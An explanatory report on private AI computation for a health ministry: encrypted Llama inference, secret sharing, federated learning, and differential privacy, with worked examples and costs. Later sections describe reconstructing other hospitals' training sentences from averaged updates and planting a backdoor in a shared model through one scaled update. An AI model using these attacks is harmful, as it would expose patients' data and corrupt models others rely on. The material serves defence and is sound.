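The server computes the right answers without seeing any of the ministry's numbers. The same multiplication in Llama-3-8B uses lists of 4,096 numbers. Rotations are slow, so developers work hard to arrange the slots well. Yu and colleagues' arrangement needs 52 rotations for one such multiplication, compared with 375 for an earlier method they adapted.

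Encryption also makes data much bigger. In *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a 3-kilobyte picture that becomes a 16-megabyte ciphertext. The server can read the model's weights, but they grow too, because it has to convert them into the same form as the encrypted data before multiplying. Llama-3-8B normally takes up about 16 gigabytes, but in *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) put its encrypted version at 112 terabytes, which they compress about a hundredfold.

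### Why the server has to keep refreshing the data

CKKS stores decimals as whole numbers multiplied by a scale. With a scale of 1,000, the number 1.5 becomes 1,500 and 2 becomes 2,000. Their product is 3,000,000, which represents 3 at a scale of a million, so the server divides by 1,000 to get back to the original scale.

That division also shrinks the modulus, the very large number at which the arithmetic wraps around like a clock. Dividing the product by 1,000 divides the modulus by 1,000 too, so a ciphertext that starts with a modulus of 10¹³ is down to 10⁴ after three multiplications. The number 3,000 still fits, but a fourth multiplication would leave a modulus of 10, which is too small to hold it. Each ciphertext can therefore go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row. A bigger starting modulus allows more of them, but it slows every operation and weakens the encryption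 unless the ciphertexts also grow.

Yu and colleagues' ciphertexts can go through 13 multiplications in a row, far too few for a model with 32 layers. The server therefore uses bootstrapping, which restores a ciphertext's capacity for multiplication without decrypting it. Otherwise, the ministry would constantly have to decrypt intermediate results and encrypt them again.

The server first treats the worn-out ciphertext as if its modulus were large again. Decrypting it at this point would give the right number plus some unknown multiple of the old modulus. The server has to remove that multiple without seeing it, which means calculating a remainder on encrypted data. Additions and multiplications can't produce a remainder exactly, so the server uses a close approximation. In *Cachemir*, the whole bootstrapping procedure takes 15 multiplications in a row to make another 13 possible. It accounts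 for 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds that each layer takes per token. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, redesigned the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, mainly to avoid bootstrapping there.

### Softmax and other awkward functions

With only addition and multiplication, a server can calculate polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1. A language model also needs other kinds of function. One is softmax, which turns a list of scores for how relevant each earlier token is into shares that add up to one:

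share of token i = e^(xᵢ) ÷ (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

Softmax contains an exponential and a division, and neither is a polynomial. Llama's activation function, SiLU, which sets how strongly each internal signal passes on, is not a polynomial either, nor is the step that rescales the signals between layers.

Developers replace each of these functions with a polynomial that stays close to it over a chosen range. Outside that range the polynomial usually grows very large, so the range has to cover everything the model might produce. But a wider range needs a polynomial with higher powers, which means more multiplications and more bootstrapping. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a given accuracy, the highest power needed grows roughly in proportion to the width of the range.

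For softmax, the server uses an identity from earlier work to narrow the range over which it must approximate the exponential. Suppose two scores give shares of 1/4 and 3/4. Squaring the shares gives 1/16 and 9/16, and dividing both by their sum, 10/16, gives 1/10 and 9/10. Softmax would give these same shares if both scores were twice as large. So the server can divide all the scores by eight, approximate the exponential over a range an eighth as wide, and then repeat the squaring step three times to get the shares for the original scores. Each repetition needs another approximate function and some bootstrapping, but only on a small part of the data.

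A few values inside a language model are far larger than the rest and would widen the range for all of them. Park and colleagues add some fixed tokens before the prompt, which keeps the values for later tokens smaller. They also mix the model's internal coordinates so that one very large value becomes many moderate ones. Developers can build most of this mixing into the weights beforehand, so it adds little or no encrypted computation.

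The approximations do little harm in tests. Yu and colleagues found that their approximated Llama-3-8B predicted Wikipedia text as well as the original and scored 71.6% on a test of recognising paraphrases, against 71.3% for the original. Fan and colleagues set the ranges for their approximations by running the model on Wikipedia and general web text and adding a 20% margin, but they acknowledge that some inputs could still fall outside. Hospital letters full of abbreviations might do so more often, and an operator who can't read the encrypted values would have trouble noticing. A ministry should therefore test the ranges on its own files.

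A different encryption scheme, TFHE, lets the server calculate these functions by looking up the answer in a table without knowing which entry it has used. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference*, moved these lookups to GPUs and made them precise enough for language models.

### How long an encrypted answer takes

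Researchers time the reading of the prompt and the writing of the answer separately. Yu and colleagues timed the writing, while *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports times for the reading, done with a program that works out how to divide the job among several GPUs.

| Who measured | Model and work | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one output token | One A100 | 96.6 seconds |
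| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 4,096-token prompt with the last 128 encrypted | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 seconds |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, one output token | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 seconds |

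Yu and colleagues' figure is their time for one layer multiplied by the model's 32 layers. They timed the parts of the calculation separately and added them up, rather than timing a whole answer. A real run may be slower, because the prepared weights take up hundreds of gigabytes and the GPU holds 80, so the server has to keep fetching or rebuilding them. Without GPUs, the same work takes more than four hours per token on a large server processor.

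Eight H100s process the prompt 3.7 times as fast as one, but use more than twice as much chip time because the GPUs spend much of it waiting for one another. Park and colleagues avoid some of the work by encrypting only the end of the prompt. The ministry could send its instructions and a clinical guideline unencrypted and encrypt only the patient's details, but the details would have to fit into 128 tokens, or about 96 words, and few patient records are that short.

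Reading has become much faster in the past year. In a 2025 result cited by Park et al., Jayashankar et al. needed 295 seconds to read 128 tokens on eight H100s. You et al. now need less than a tenth of that time, also on eight H100s.

Even so, a 200-word summary is about 267 tokens, and at 96.6 seconds per token, one A100 would take about seven hours to write it. Suppose the ministry needs a million output tokens a day, enough for 3,750 such summaries. Rounding to 100 seconds per token, that is 100 million seconds of chip time a day, which would keep about 1,157 A100s running without pause, before counting the work of reading the records. At a rental price of $2 an hour per A100, if that is what they cost, the ministry would pay about $55,500 a day. A single sealed B200, at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured with unmodified software, could write a million tokens in about 15 minutes, though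 that isn't a like-for-like comparison.

Llama-3-8B is also a small model from 2024, and DeepSeek v3 has 84 times as many weights. DeepSeek v3 normally saves computation by using only some of its weights for each token, chosen according to the text. A server that can't read the text can't easily choose them, so it would lose much of the saving.

Al Badawi and colleagues found 20 systems that run whole language models under CKKS, none with more than 8 billion weights. Only a fifth of the systems they surveyed use an unmodified model and encrypt the entire prompt. The rest retrain the model, change its design or leave part of the text readable. Al Badawi and colleagues consider encrypted inference impractical for many uses where a person is waiting for the answer. They work at Duality Technologies, which develops encrypted computing products, so they have no commercial reason to exaggerate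 the difficulty.

### Splitting a secret between computers

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the simplest version of MPC, in which the owner of a number splits it into random pieces, called shares, that add up to the number. The example below uses arithmetic modulo 101, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101.

Suppose three computers must add 42 and 25 without learning either number. The owner of the 42 splits it into 17, 90 and 36, which add up to 143, or 42 modulo 101. The owner of the 25 splits it into 60, 50 and 16, which add up to 126, or 25 modulo 101. Each computer receives one share of each number. The 17 alone reveals nothing about the 42, because the other two shares could make the total anything from 0 to 100 modulo 101. Even two computers that combine their shares can't work out either number without the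 third share.

To add the numbers, each computer adds its own two shares. The results are 77, 39 and 52, which add up to 168, or 67 modulo 101. The computers don't need to communicate until they reveal the answer.

Multiplication is harder, as *SecureRouter* (2026), a paper on private inference, explains, because the computers have to exchange messages. The usual method relies on three numbers prepared in advance, a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. Each computer holds a share of all three, and nobody knows the full values. To multiply x by y, the computers work out and publish d = x − a and e = y − b. These reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

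xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de

Everyone now knows d and e, so each computer can calculate its own share of db and ea. One of them adds de, so that it counts only once. If a = 10 and b = 7, the calculation looks like this:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 17 | 90 | 36 | 42 |
| y | 60 | 50 | 16 | 25 |
| a | 50 | 30 | 31 | 10 |
| b | 20 | 40 | 48 | 7 |
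| c = ab | 12 | 18 | 40 | 70 |
| d = x − a (published) | 68 | 60 | 5 | 32 |
| e = y − b (published) | 40 | 10 | 69 | 18 |
| xy | 7 | 20 | 13 | 40 |

The true product is 1,050, which leaves a remainder of 40 when divided by 101. Real systems use a far larger modulus so that answers don't wrap around like this.

The computers can use each triple only once. If they hid two secrets with the same a, anyone could subtract one published number from the other and learn the difference between the secrets. A long calculation therefore needs a very large number of triples.

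### MPC with a language model

If the weights are public, each computer can multiply its share of the data by them without communicating. Most of the communication comes from computing functions like softmax and from multiplying one secret by another, which the model does when it compares tokens.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses two servers and a technique called function secret sharing to compute the awkward functions. Before the ministry sends anything, a dealer gives each server a different key for each function. The servers add a random mask to the secret number and reveal the masked result. Each server then applies its key to that result and gets a share of the function's value. One pass over 64 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B took 10.6 seconds, with one GPU per server. That is much faster than the homomorphic encryption results, although FuseFSS was tested on prompts half as long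 and on different GPUs.

The 10.6 seconds don't include the time to make and send the keys. Each pass uses up 160 gigabytes of keys, or 2.5 gigabytes per token. Making them took another 6.6 seconds, and sending them over a fast local network, at 1 gigabyte a second, would take 160 seconds. The dealer can send the keys overnight, but the servers then have to store them.

The distance between the servers also affects speed. Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds for BERT-Base, an older and much smaller model that classifies text, with a fast connection between the GPUs. They project 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds between more distant sites. Each server exchanged about 0.9 gigabytes with the other during the measured run. Most of the added time would come from moving data, so faster GPUs wouldn't help much.

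The method also assumes that the two servers don't collude. If they pool their shares, they can read everything, and the ministry couldn't detect it. Hiring two rival cloud companies wouldn't remove this risk if both came from the same country, because one government could order both to hand over their shares. The ministry would do better to run one of the servers itself, although it would then need GPUs and a fast connection to the other server. The dealer has to be independent as well, because it knows the masks and could read the data with either server's help.

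In *FuseFSS* both servers know the model's weights, so a company that keeps its best model secret won't want to give a copy to another operator. It could split the weights into shares too, but then the servers would have to communicate for the multiplications they now do separately. Homomorphic encryption suits the company better, because the weights stay on its own machines and only the ministry holds the key.

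Some systems need only the customer and the provider, so no outside companies can collude, but these systems have been much slower. Ma and colleagues ran one of them, BOLT, on a version of BERT with a 128-token input. The run took five to six minutes and exchanged 58 gigabytes, though it used ordinary processors, so GPUs might narrow the gap.

### Combining the two methods

BOLT uses homomorphic encryption for large matrix multiplications, to limit network traffic, and MPC for nonlinear functions, which would otherwise need long polynomials. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work the same way to process much longer documents. It needs no bootstrapping, because moving the data into MPC and back produces fresh ciphertexts.

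Most language models compare every token with every other, so a prompt 16 times as long needs about 256 times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues use Mamba-2, which carries a running summary from one token to the next, so the work grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. Their system processed 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) in 77.3 minutes on one A100 and 36 minutes on four. Accuracy was close to that of the unencrypted model.

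One A100 could therefore process about 18 such documents a day. That might be acceptable for a few highly sensitive files, but the model has only 12 layers and its developers had to retrain it to work with the approximations. The ministry's own computer would also have to take part throughout the computation.

### Chips built for encryption

Several research groups have designed chips for homomorphic encryption and report much higher speeds than ordinary processors reach. Those speeds come from simulations, so buyers can't yet judge from them how a finished chip would perform. Jayashankar and colleagues consider the designs impractical for wide use at present because they need the most advanced manufacturing and are expensive to make.

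Measurements on GPUs are a better guide. One bootstrapping operation takes 18.8 milliseconds on a single H100, according to You et al., and Jayashankar et al. reduced this to 7.5 milliseconds with several GPUs. On small models, their GPUs are already within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest speed that chip designers report. Even if a finished chip reached that speed, and the speed carried over to language models, encrypted models would still be more than a thousand times slower than ordinary ones.

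Moving data could remain a bottleneck whatever chip is used. In *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) calculate that passing 1,024 tokens between GPUs takes 1.3 gigabytes of traffic if the tokens are encrypted and 2 megabytes if they aren't. Even for BERT-Base, the evaluation keys take up about 20 gigabytes, and each customer has a different set. A provider with 100 customers would need 2 terabytes for keys alone, far more than a GPU's memory holds. Chen, Xu and colleagues warn that published speeds usually assume all this data is already in fast memory, which is unlikely on a cloud that many customers share.

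### A private answer can still be wrong

Neither method, as these systems use it, proves that the server ran the right model. Homomorphic encryption protects confidentiality but doesn't guarantee a correct result, as Jayashankar and colleagues state. A provider could charge for an expensive model and run a cheaper one, or change the weights so that the model recommends a particular drug. The ministry would see no sign of this when it decrypted the answer.

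MPC has the same weakness. If Computer 2 in the example adds 1 to its share of the product, the result comes out as 41 instead of 40, and the other computers can't detect the error. Most of the systems here assume that every party follows the procedure, though it may try to learn what it can along the way. Stronger versions of MPC detect cheating but require extra work.

Enclaves do better on this point, because attestation lets the ministry check which program is running. Cryptographers can also produce proofs that a computation was done correctly, though this takes more computing. Without such proofs, a ministry that replaced enclaves with encrypted computation could keep its files secret without trusting the chip maker, but would still rely on the provider to do the work honestly.

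### Where both methods are already practical

Small models run on encrypted data quickly enough for real use. You et al. ran BERT-Base on a 128-token text in 15 seconds on one H100, and in 24.6 seconds on an A100, where an earlier system had needed 602 seconds. A ministry could use such a model to sort old patient letters by diagnosis. A 500-word letter would take about six passes, so one H100 could sort roughly 960 letters a day. This would be slow for a national archive but reasonable for a research project on a few thousand patients.

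Private lookup takes even less computation. Suppose a server holds four records, 5, 8, 3 and 9, and a user wants the third one without revealing which it is. The user sends an encrypted list, (0, 0, 1, 0). The server multiplies each record by the matching entry and adds the results, which gives an encrypted 3. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so the calculation doesn't need bootstrapping. The server must process every record each time, because skipping one would reveal that the user didn't want it. Apple has used homomorphic encryption since 2024 to let iPhones look up unknown callers without revealing the number to the server.

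Sums are the easiest case for both methods. Adding ciphertexts uses none of their capacity for multiplication, and adding shares needs no communication until the end. Employers in Boston have used MPC to measure the pay gap between men and women across the city without showing anyone their payrolls.

For language models, running an open model on one's own machines is often better than encryption. The model that ran well on Buterin's laptop is more than four times the size of any in Al Badawi and colleagues' survey. A ministry content with an open model of that size can buy a few machines and keep its files on them. Encryption is worth the overhead when the ministry needs a small model whose owner won't release it, or when the data belong to several organisations that won't show them to one another. Hospitals training a model together are in the second position, and they mostly need to add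 up one another's updates, which takes little overhead with either method.

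## Does federated learning keep data at home, and what does the shared model lose?

Federated learning keeps the raw records at home, but the updates each site sends contain information about them, and some of it stays in the finished model. In one recent test, a participant reconstructed other participants' sentences word for word from the combined updates. The shared model usually scores close to one trained on pooled data, but the gap is much larger when participants add enough noise to provably limit what leaks.

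### How the averaging works

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed the standard method, federated averaging, for phones. If a group of hospitals used it, each would train its copy of the model for one or more passes through its own records, then send the new weights to a coordinator. The coordinator would average them in proportion to the number of records each hospital holds.

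If hospital k has n_k of the n records and sends back the value w_k for some weight, the new shared value is

w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Suppose one hospital has 900 records and gets a value of 1.0 for a given weight in the model, and another has 100 records and gets 3.0 for the same weight. The coordinator averages the two values in proportion to the number of records, which gives 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.2. It does the same for every other weight.

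Averaging only makes sense because every participant starts each round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each network on different examples. The average of the two networks performed badly when they had started from different random weights, but better than either network when they had started from the same weights.

Phones and hospitals often have slow connections, so each site can train for longer before sending an update. In these experiments, this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending an update after every small step. Developers of much larger models now use the same method to train across distant sites.

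### Why unlike hospitals pull the model apart

Longer local training causes problems when the sites' patients differ. Suppose the hospital with 900 records treats mostly adults and its best value for a weight w is 1.0, while the hospital with 100 records treats children and its best value is 3.0. The error per record is (w − 1)² at the first hospital and 9(w − 3)² at the second. The factor of 9 is there because the children's results depend more heavily on w. The total error over all 1,000 records is 900(w − 1)² + 900(w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 2.0.

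If each hospital trains until it reaches its own best value, 1.0 at one and 3.0 at the other, federated averaging gives a weighted average of 1.2. Another round gives 1.2 again, because both hospitals start from 1.2 and return to their own best values. If they took one small step per round, they would reach 2.0, but only after many more rounds.

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this client drift and prove that it slows training even when every site takes part in every round and uses all its data. They propose that each site track the direction in which its own data push the model, while the coordinator tracks the average direction. Each site then corrects its training steps by the difference between the two. This works no matter how much the data differ between sites, but each site must send two sets of numbers per round instead of one.

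The effect of drift varies widely. In early experiments, *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) found that accuracy fell by up to 6.5% on handwritten digits, 37% on small photographs and 40% on spoken commands as the sites' data became less alike. Plain averaging can still reach a good answer on unlike data under certain assumptions, and *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) describes the theory as unsettled.

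Drift also occurs outside the laboratory. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes three real sites that trained a model to outline damage on brain scans, using 50 rounds with one pass through the data in each. With more passes per round, the results abruptly got worse. Extra rounds improved the model for some sites and harmed it for others, so someone had to decide when to stop training and which sites' patients to favour.

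### How close it comes to pooled training

*Med-MMFL* (Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) compared six federated methods with ordinary pooled training on five public medical datasets, divided among three or five hospitals, most of them simulated. The table gives the pooled score and the best federated score for each task, out of 100. The tasks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

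| Task | Pooled | Best federated |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours on MRI scans | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| Finding disease on chest X-rays | 92.4 | 84.8 |
| Matching X-rays to heart tracings and blood tests | 41.4 | 38.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about pathology images | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Questions about a patient's records and X-rays | 52.4 | 51.6 |

The federated column overstates the method's performance, because it shows the best of many runs and a real consortium couldn't know beforehand which run would do best. When Chhetri and colleagues divided the brain scans by the centres that had supplied them, the best method scored 82.4. Differences between hospitals' patients don't explain the large loss on chest X-rays, since it was just as large when every simulated hospital had a similar mix. FedProx, which penalises a hospital's model for moving away from the shared one, did best when data differed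 between hospitals, but it came first in only 7 of 16 such settings.

Hospitals that can't pool their data usually get a better model by joining a federation than by training alone. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* used answers from 46,570 people in 27 countries. Models trained on a single site's data averaged 82% accuracy, compared with 84% for the federated model and 85% for the model trained on pooled data. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* reports a federated model that matched pooled training at the participating clinics and did better at clinics outside the group. The suggested reason is that averaging stops the model from fitting any one clinic too closely.

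Federated learning mainly helps sites whose own models perform poorly on other sites' patients or have little training data. In *Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk*, researchers trained a skin-cancer model on patients from Cologne, Bonn and Munich. Performance rose by 63% on the Munich patients but fell by up to 2% on the other two groups, so hospitals like those in Cologne and Bonn would need another reason to take part.

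*Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned with federated learning performed nearly as well as models trained on pooled data, and better than models trained at a single institution, on medical exam questions and financial texts. Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated learning platform, tested its own product using public data that it had divided up artificially.

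Most studies in this field divide data artificially to simulate separate institutions. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* reviewed 68 studies, of which only six actually trained across separate institutions and 12 tested the model on outside data.

Two of the largest real-world projects produced useful models. In one, 71 institutions on six continents trained a model on scans of 6,314 people with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model, published in 2022, was 33% better than one trained on public scans at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons aim to remove. In the other, a European project called MELLODDY, ten competing drug companies trained models together from 2019 to 2022 on 2.6 billion confidential results from tests of chemical compounds. Every company's predictions improved, though the gains tapered off as the companies added data. By comparison, the French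 and British supercomputing centres have so far only announced plans. Both projects support the hope of Kryś and colleagues that countries could cooperate on AI without their data crossing a border.

### Reading sentences out of an update

In the cancer review, 36 of the 68 studies relied on keeping the data at home as their only protection. A very small model shows why that isn't enough. Suppose it predicts a risk by multiplying a patient's age and blood pressure by two weights and adding a third number, and a hospital trains it for one step on one patient. The raw change to each weight is the model's error times that weight's input, and the change to the third number is the error alone. If the changes are 31, 70 and 0.5, anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third and learn that the patient is 62 and has a blood pressure of 140.

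Larger models and larger batches mix many records together, so attackers have to search for the original data. In the general method, gradient inversion, the attacker starts with random data, calculates the update it would cause, and adjusts the data until the calculated update matches the observed one. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) explains that with text, the attacker then has to turn the resulting numbers back into words. This is harder than recovering a picture, where a slightly wrong pixel hardly matters.

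Until recently, the strongest attacks on text assumed that the attacker was the coordinator, who can follow the rules and still see each participant's update separately. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker much less access in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*. Their attacker is an ordinary participant that follows the rules, works out the average update by comparing the shared model before and after a round, and subtracts its own contribution.

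The attack first finds out which words the others used. In the models mainly studied, each token has its own row in an input table, and training changes only the rows of tokens that occur in the text. The attack then builds candidate sentences from those tokens, guided by the update and by the model's estimate of how fluent each one is. For each candidate, it calculates the update the sentence would have caused and checks whether the observed average contains it. Once it has confirmed a sentence, it subtracts that sentence's contribution, which makes the remaining ones easier to find.

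In one test, four other participants each trained a 160-million-weight Pythia model on 32 short extracts from film reviews. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 extracts exactly, 51 on the first pass and 49 after repeated subtraction. It accepted no false extracts. When the average covered 512 extracts, the attacker still recovered more than 40% of them.

The attack works fully only on one family of model designs, and recovery falls towards zero as the average covers more text. Shrikanth and colleagues assumed that participants retrain the whole model. Many real projects, like Sherpa.ai's benchmark, train and send only a small set of added weights, which would give this attack less information. Attacks have improved quickly, though, so a hospital shouldn't rely on this for protection. Whether the law treats such an update as personal data when it crosses a border is a separate question.

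An attacker may also want to know only whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can be damaging if the model was trained on patients of an HIV clinic. To test this on a finished model, an attacker usually compares how well it predicts the suspected record with how well it predicts similar records it has never seen. For an update, the checking step used by Shrikanth and colleagues is a more direct test. An attacker who suspects that a sentence is in another hospital's files can calculate the update it would produce and look for that in the average. On short extracts from film reviews, every sentence that passed the check was genuine. On longer extracts from emails, of up to 96 tokens, a third of those that passed were wrong, so the evidence is weaker for text as long as a typical patient letter.

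### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the coordinator. In the earlier example, each hospital multiplies its value by its number of records, giving 900 and 300. The two hospitals agree on a secret random number, say 4,517. The first adds it to 900 and sends 5,417, and the second subtracts it from 300 and sends −4,217. The coordinator adds the two messages to get 1,200, then divides by 1,000 records to get the average, 1.2, without seeing either hospital's value.

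In a larger group, each pair of hospitals agrees on its own mask, and all the masks cancel in the total. If one hospital's connection fails during a round, its partners' masks no longer cancel. In practical versions, hospitals therefore hold fragments of one another's secrets, so that enough of them together can remove the leftover masks. Hospitals can instead use homomorphic encryption, which lets the coordinator add up ciphertexts it can't read.

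Masks add little computation because the coordinator still only adds, but they protect only the separate updates. With two hospitals, the first can subtract its own 900 from the total and learn the second's 300. With five, the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues still works because it needs only the average. Secure aggregation therefore helps against a coordinator that might inspect individual updates, especially in large groups, but it doesn't make the average safe to publish.

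### What the privacy guarantee means

When Shrikanth and colleagues added random noise to the updates, the number of sentences the attack recovered fell from 100 to zero at every noise level they tried. Clipping, which caps the size of an update, made no difference by itself.

Differential privacy combines the two. The trainer caps how far any one record can push the model, then adds noise in proportion to that cap. The formal guarantee compares two archives, D and D′, that differ by one record. M is the training procedure, including its random noise, and S is any set of possible results:

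P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that one record from the result. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so a result with a 1% chance without a patient's record can have at most about a 7.4% chance with it. At ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, so a 0.03% chance could rise to about 89%. Real leaks are usually much smaller than this limit, but only the limit also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. δ is a small extra allowance, which trainers set close to zero.

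The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens in Google's language model of the same name, which has a billion weights. A patient whose notes filled ten such sequences would have a guarantee of only ε = 20 for the whole file, which is almost no protection.

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, in its own data centre rather than across several sites, so the model shows the effect of the noise without that of drift. The table compares its scores, out of 100, with those of a similar-sized Google model trained without differential privacy and of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019.

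| Test | Gemma 3 1B, no guarantee | VaultGemma 1B, ε ≤ 2 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 71.3 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the sensible end of a story | 61.0 | 39.1 | 47.9 |
| Questions about social situations | 49.3 | 46.2 | not given |
| Trivia | 39.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

The two Google models also differ in their training recipes, so noise may not account for the whole gap. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. In return, VaultGemma never continued with the original text when Google prompted it with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages. Every earlier Gemma model did so at a measurable rate.

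A health ministry would more likely take an existing model and fine-tune it privately. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports the effect on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. When sorting news stories by topic, the model was right 90% of the time without noise, 77% at ε = 8 and 75% at ε = 3. On a harder test, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 80% without noise to 48% at ε = 8 and 46% at ε = 3. Most of the loss had already occurred at ε = 8, so a ministry that accepts that setting might as well consider the stronger privacy of ε = 3.

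Noise makes rare facts especially hard for a model to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-weight model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that appeared after its original training. They asked it to write articles on those products and checked each claim. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the claims were correct. Fine-tuning without noise raised this to 37.7%, but with noise at ε = 8 it was 31.6%, so that training had not measurably improved the model's knowledge of the products.

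In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times per pass. Differential privacy is roughly meant to have this effect, since a fact found in only one patient's file is a fact about that patient. But it also prevents the kind of learning a hospital needs if it wants a model to recognise a disease with a dozen known cases.

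The noise added for differential privacy can help when a model has memorised a small archive too closely. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports that versions of a model tuned on clinical text with differential privacy predicted ordinary sentences better than the version tuned without it. The test used 50 sentences with no clinical content, so it provides little evidence of whether the private versions were good at medicine.

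A federation must also decide who adds the noise. If the coordinator does it, the hospitals must trust the coordinator with their updates. If each hospital adds enough to protect itself alone, the total noise is much larger than necessary. With secure aggregation, each hospital can add a share, because only the sum needs the full amount. With 16 hospitals, each would add noise a quarter as large as the total needed, because independent noise partly cancels. If some hospitals pooled what they know, they could subtract their own shares and leave the others with less protection.

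### A poisoned update behind a mask

A hospital, or an intruder in its network, can also send a false update. If the hospital with 100 records sent 41 instead of 3.0, the average would become 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 41 = 5.0. A coordinator that saw both values would question the 41, but with masks it sees only the total. It might notice a jump in the average, but it couldn't tell which hospital caused it, and a careful attacker would avoid an obvious jump.

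In 2018, researchers at Cornell Tech showed that a single participant, chosen for a single round, could scale up its update so that it effectively replaced the shared model with its own version. The new model immediately performed its hidden task perfectly and still did its ordinary work. One hidden task was to make a text predictor finish certain sentences with a word the attacker chose, which in a clinical model could be the name of a drug.

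The proposed remedies each give up something:

- Each hospital can attach a cryptographic proof that its masked update lies within agreed limits. If the limits were 0 and 4, the small hospital could move the average no further than 1.3. The proofs take extra computing, and a patient attacker can stay within the limits for many rounds.
- The coordinator can add up the updates in several small groups, compare the group averages and discard the odd ones. The smaller the group, the less the masks hide.
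- A secure enclave can unmask and inspect the updates one by one, which brings back the need to trust the chip maker and the owner of the building.
- The hospitals can test the model on their own records after each round. This catches general damage, but not a hidden task that nobody thinks to test for.

Adding noise and capping each hospital's influence also weaken a poisoned update, though the cap has to apply to the hospital as a whole and not only to each record. Contracts and testing are probably enough for a few public hospitals that know and can sue one another, but an open network of strangers could not rely on them.

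### Modules that an owner can withdraw

Ordinary federated learning averages the hospitals' contributions together, so a hospital that leaves can't take its own back. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, keeps the contributions separate. It starts with a public model of 7 billion weights. Each data owner copies part of the model, called an expert, and trains the copy on its own data while the public version stays frozen. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen version, the experts can be combined later even though their owners never trained together.

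Each expert comes with a short list of numbers describing the kind of text it suits. The finished model uses these lists to choose four of its eight experts for each token. An owner can withdraw by having its expert and list deleted. No other part of the model has trained on that owner's data, so the deletion also removes the data's influence. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks.

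The owners need GPUs, but they don't need a fast connection or a common timetable. Training the public model on a trillion tokens took three days on 512 H100s. Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, which would take eight H100s about ten days at the same speed per GPU, and somewhat longer in practice because the frozen part has to run alongside.

Shi and colleagues tested the idea on seven collections that stood in for private data, such as news, computer code and Reddit posts. The average score across 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4. Most of the gain came in mathematics, from 8.2 to 48.5, and in programming, from 1.1 to 17.2. In a smaller version with four collections, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the same data at once scored 51.5 with about twice the computing.

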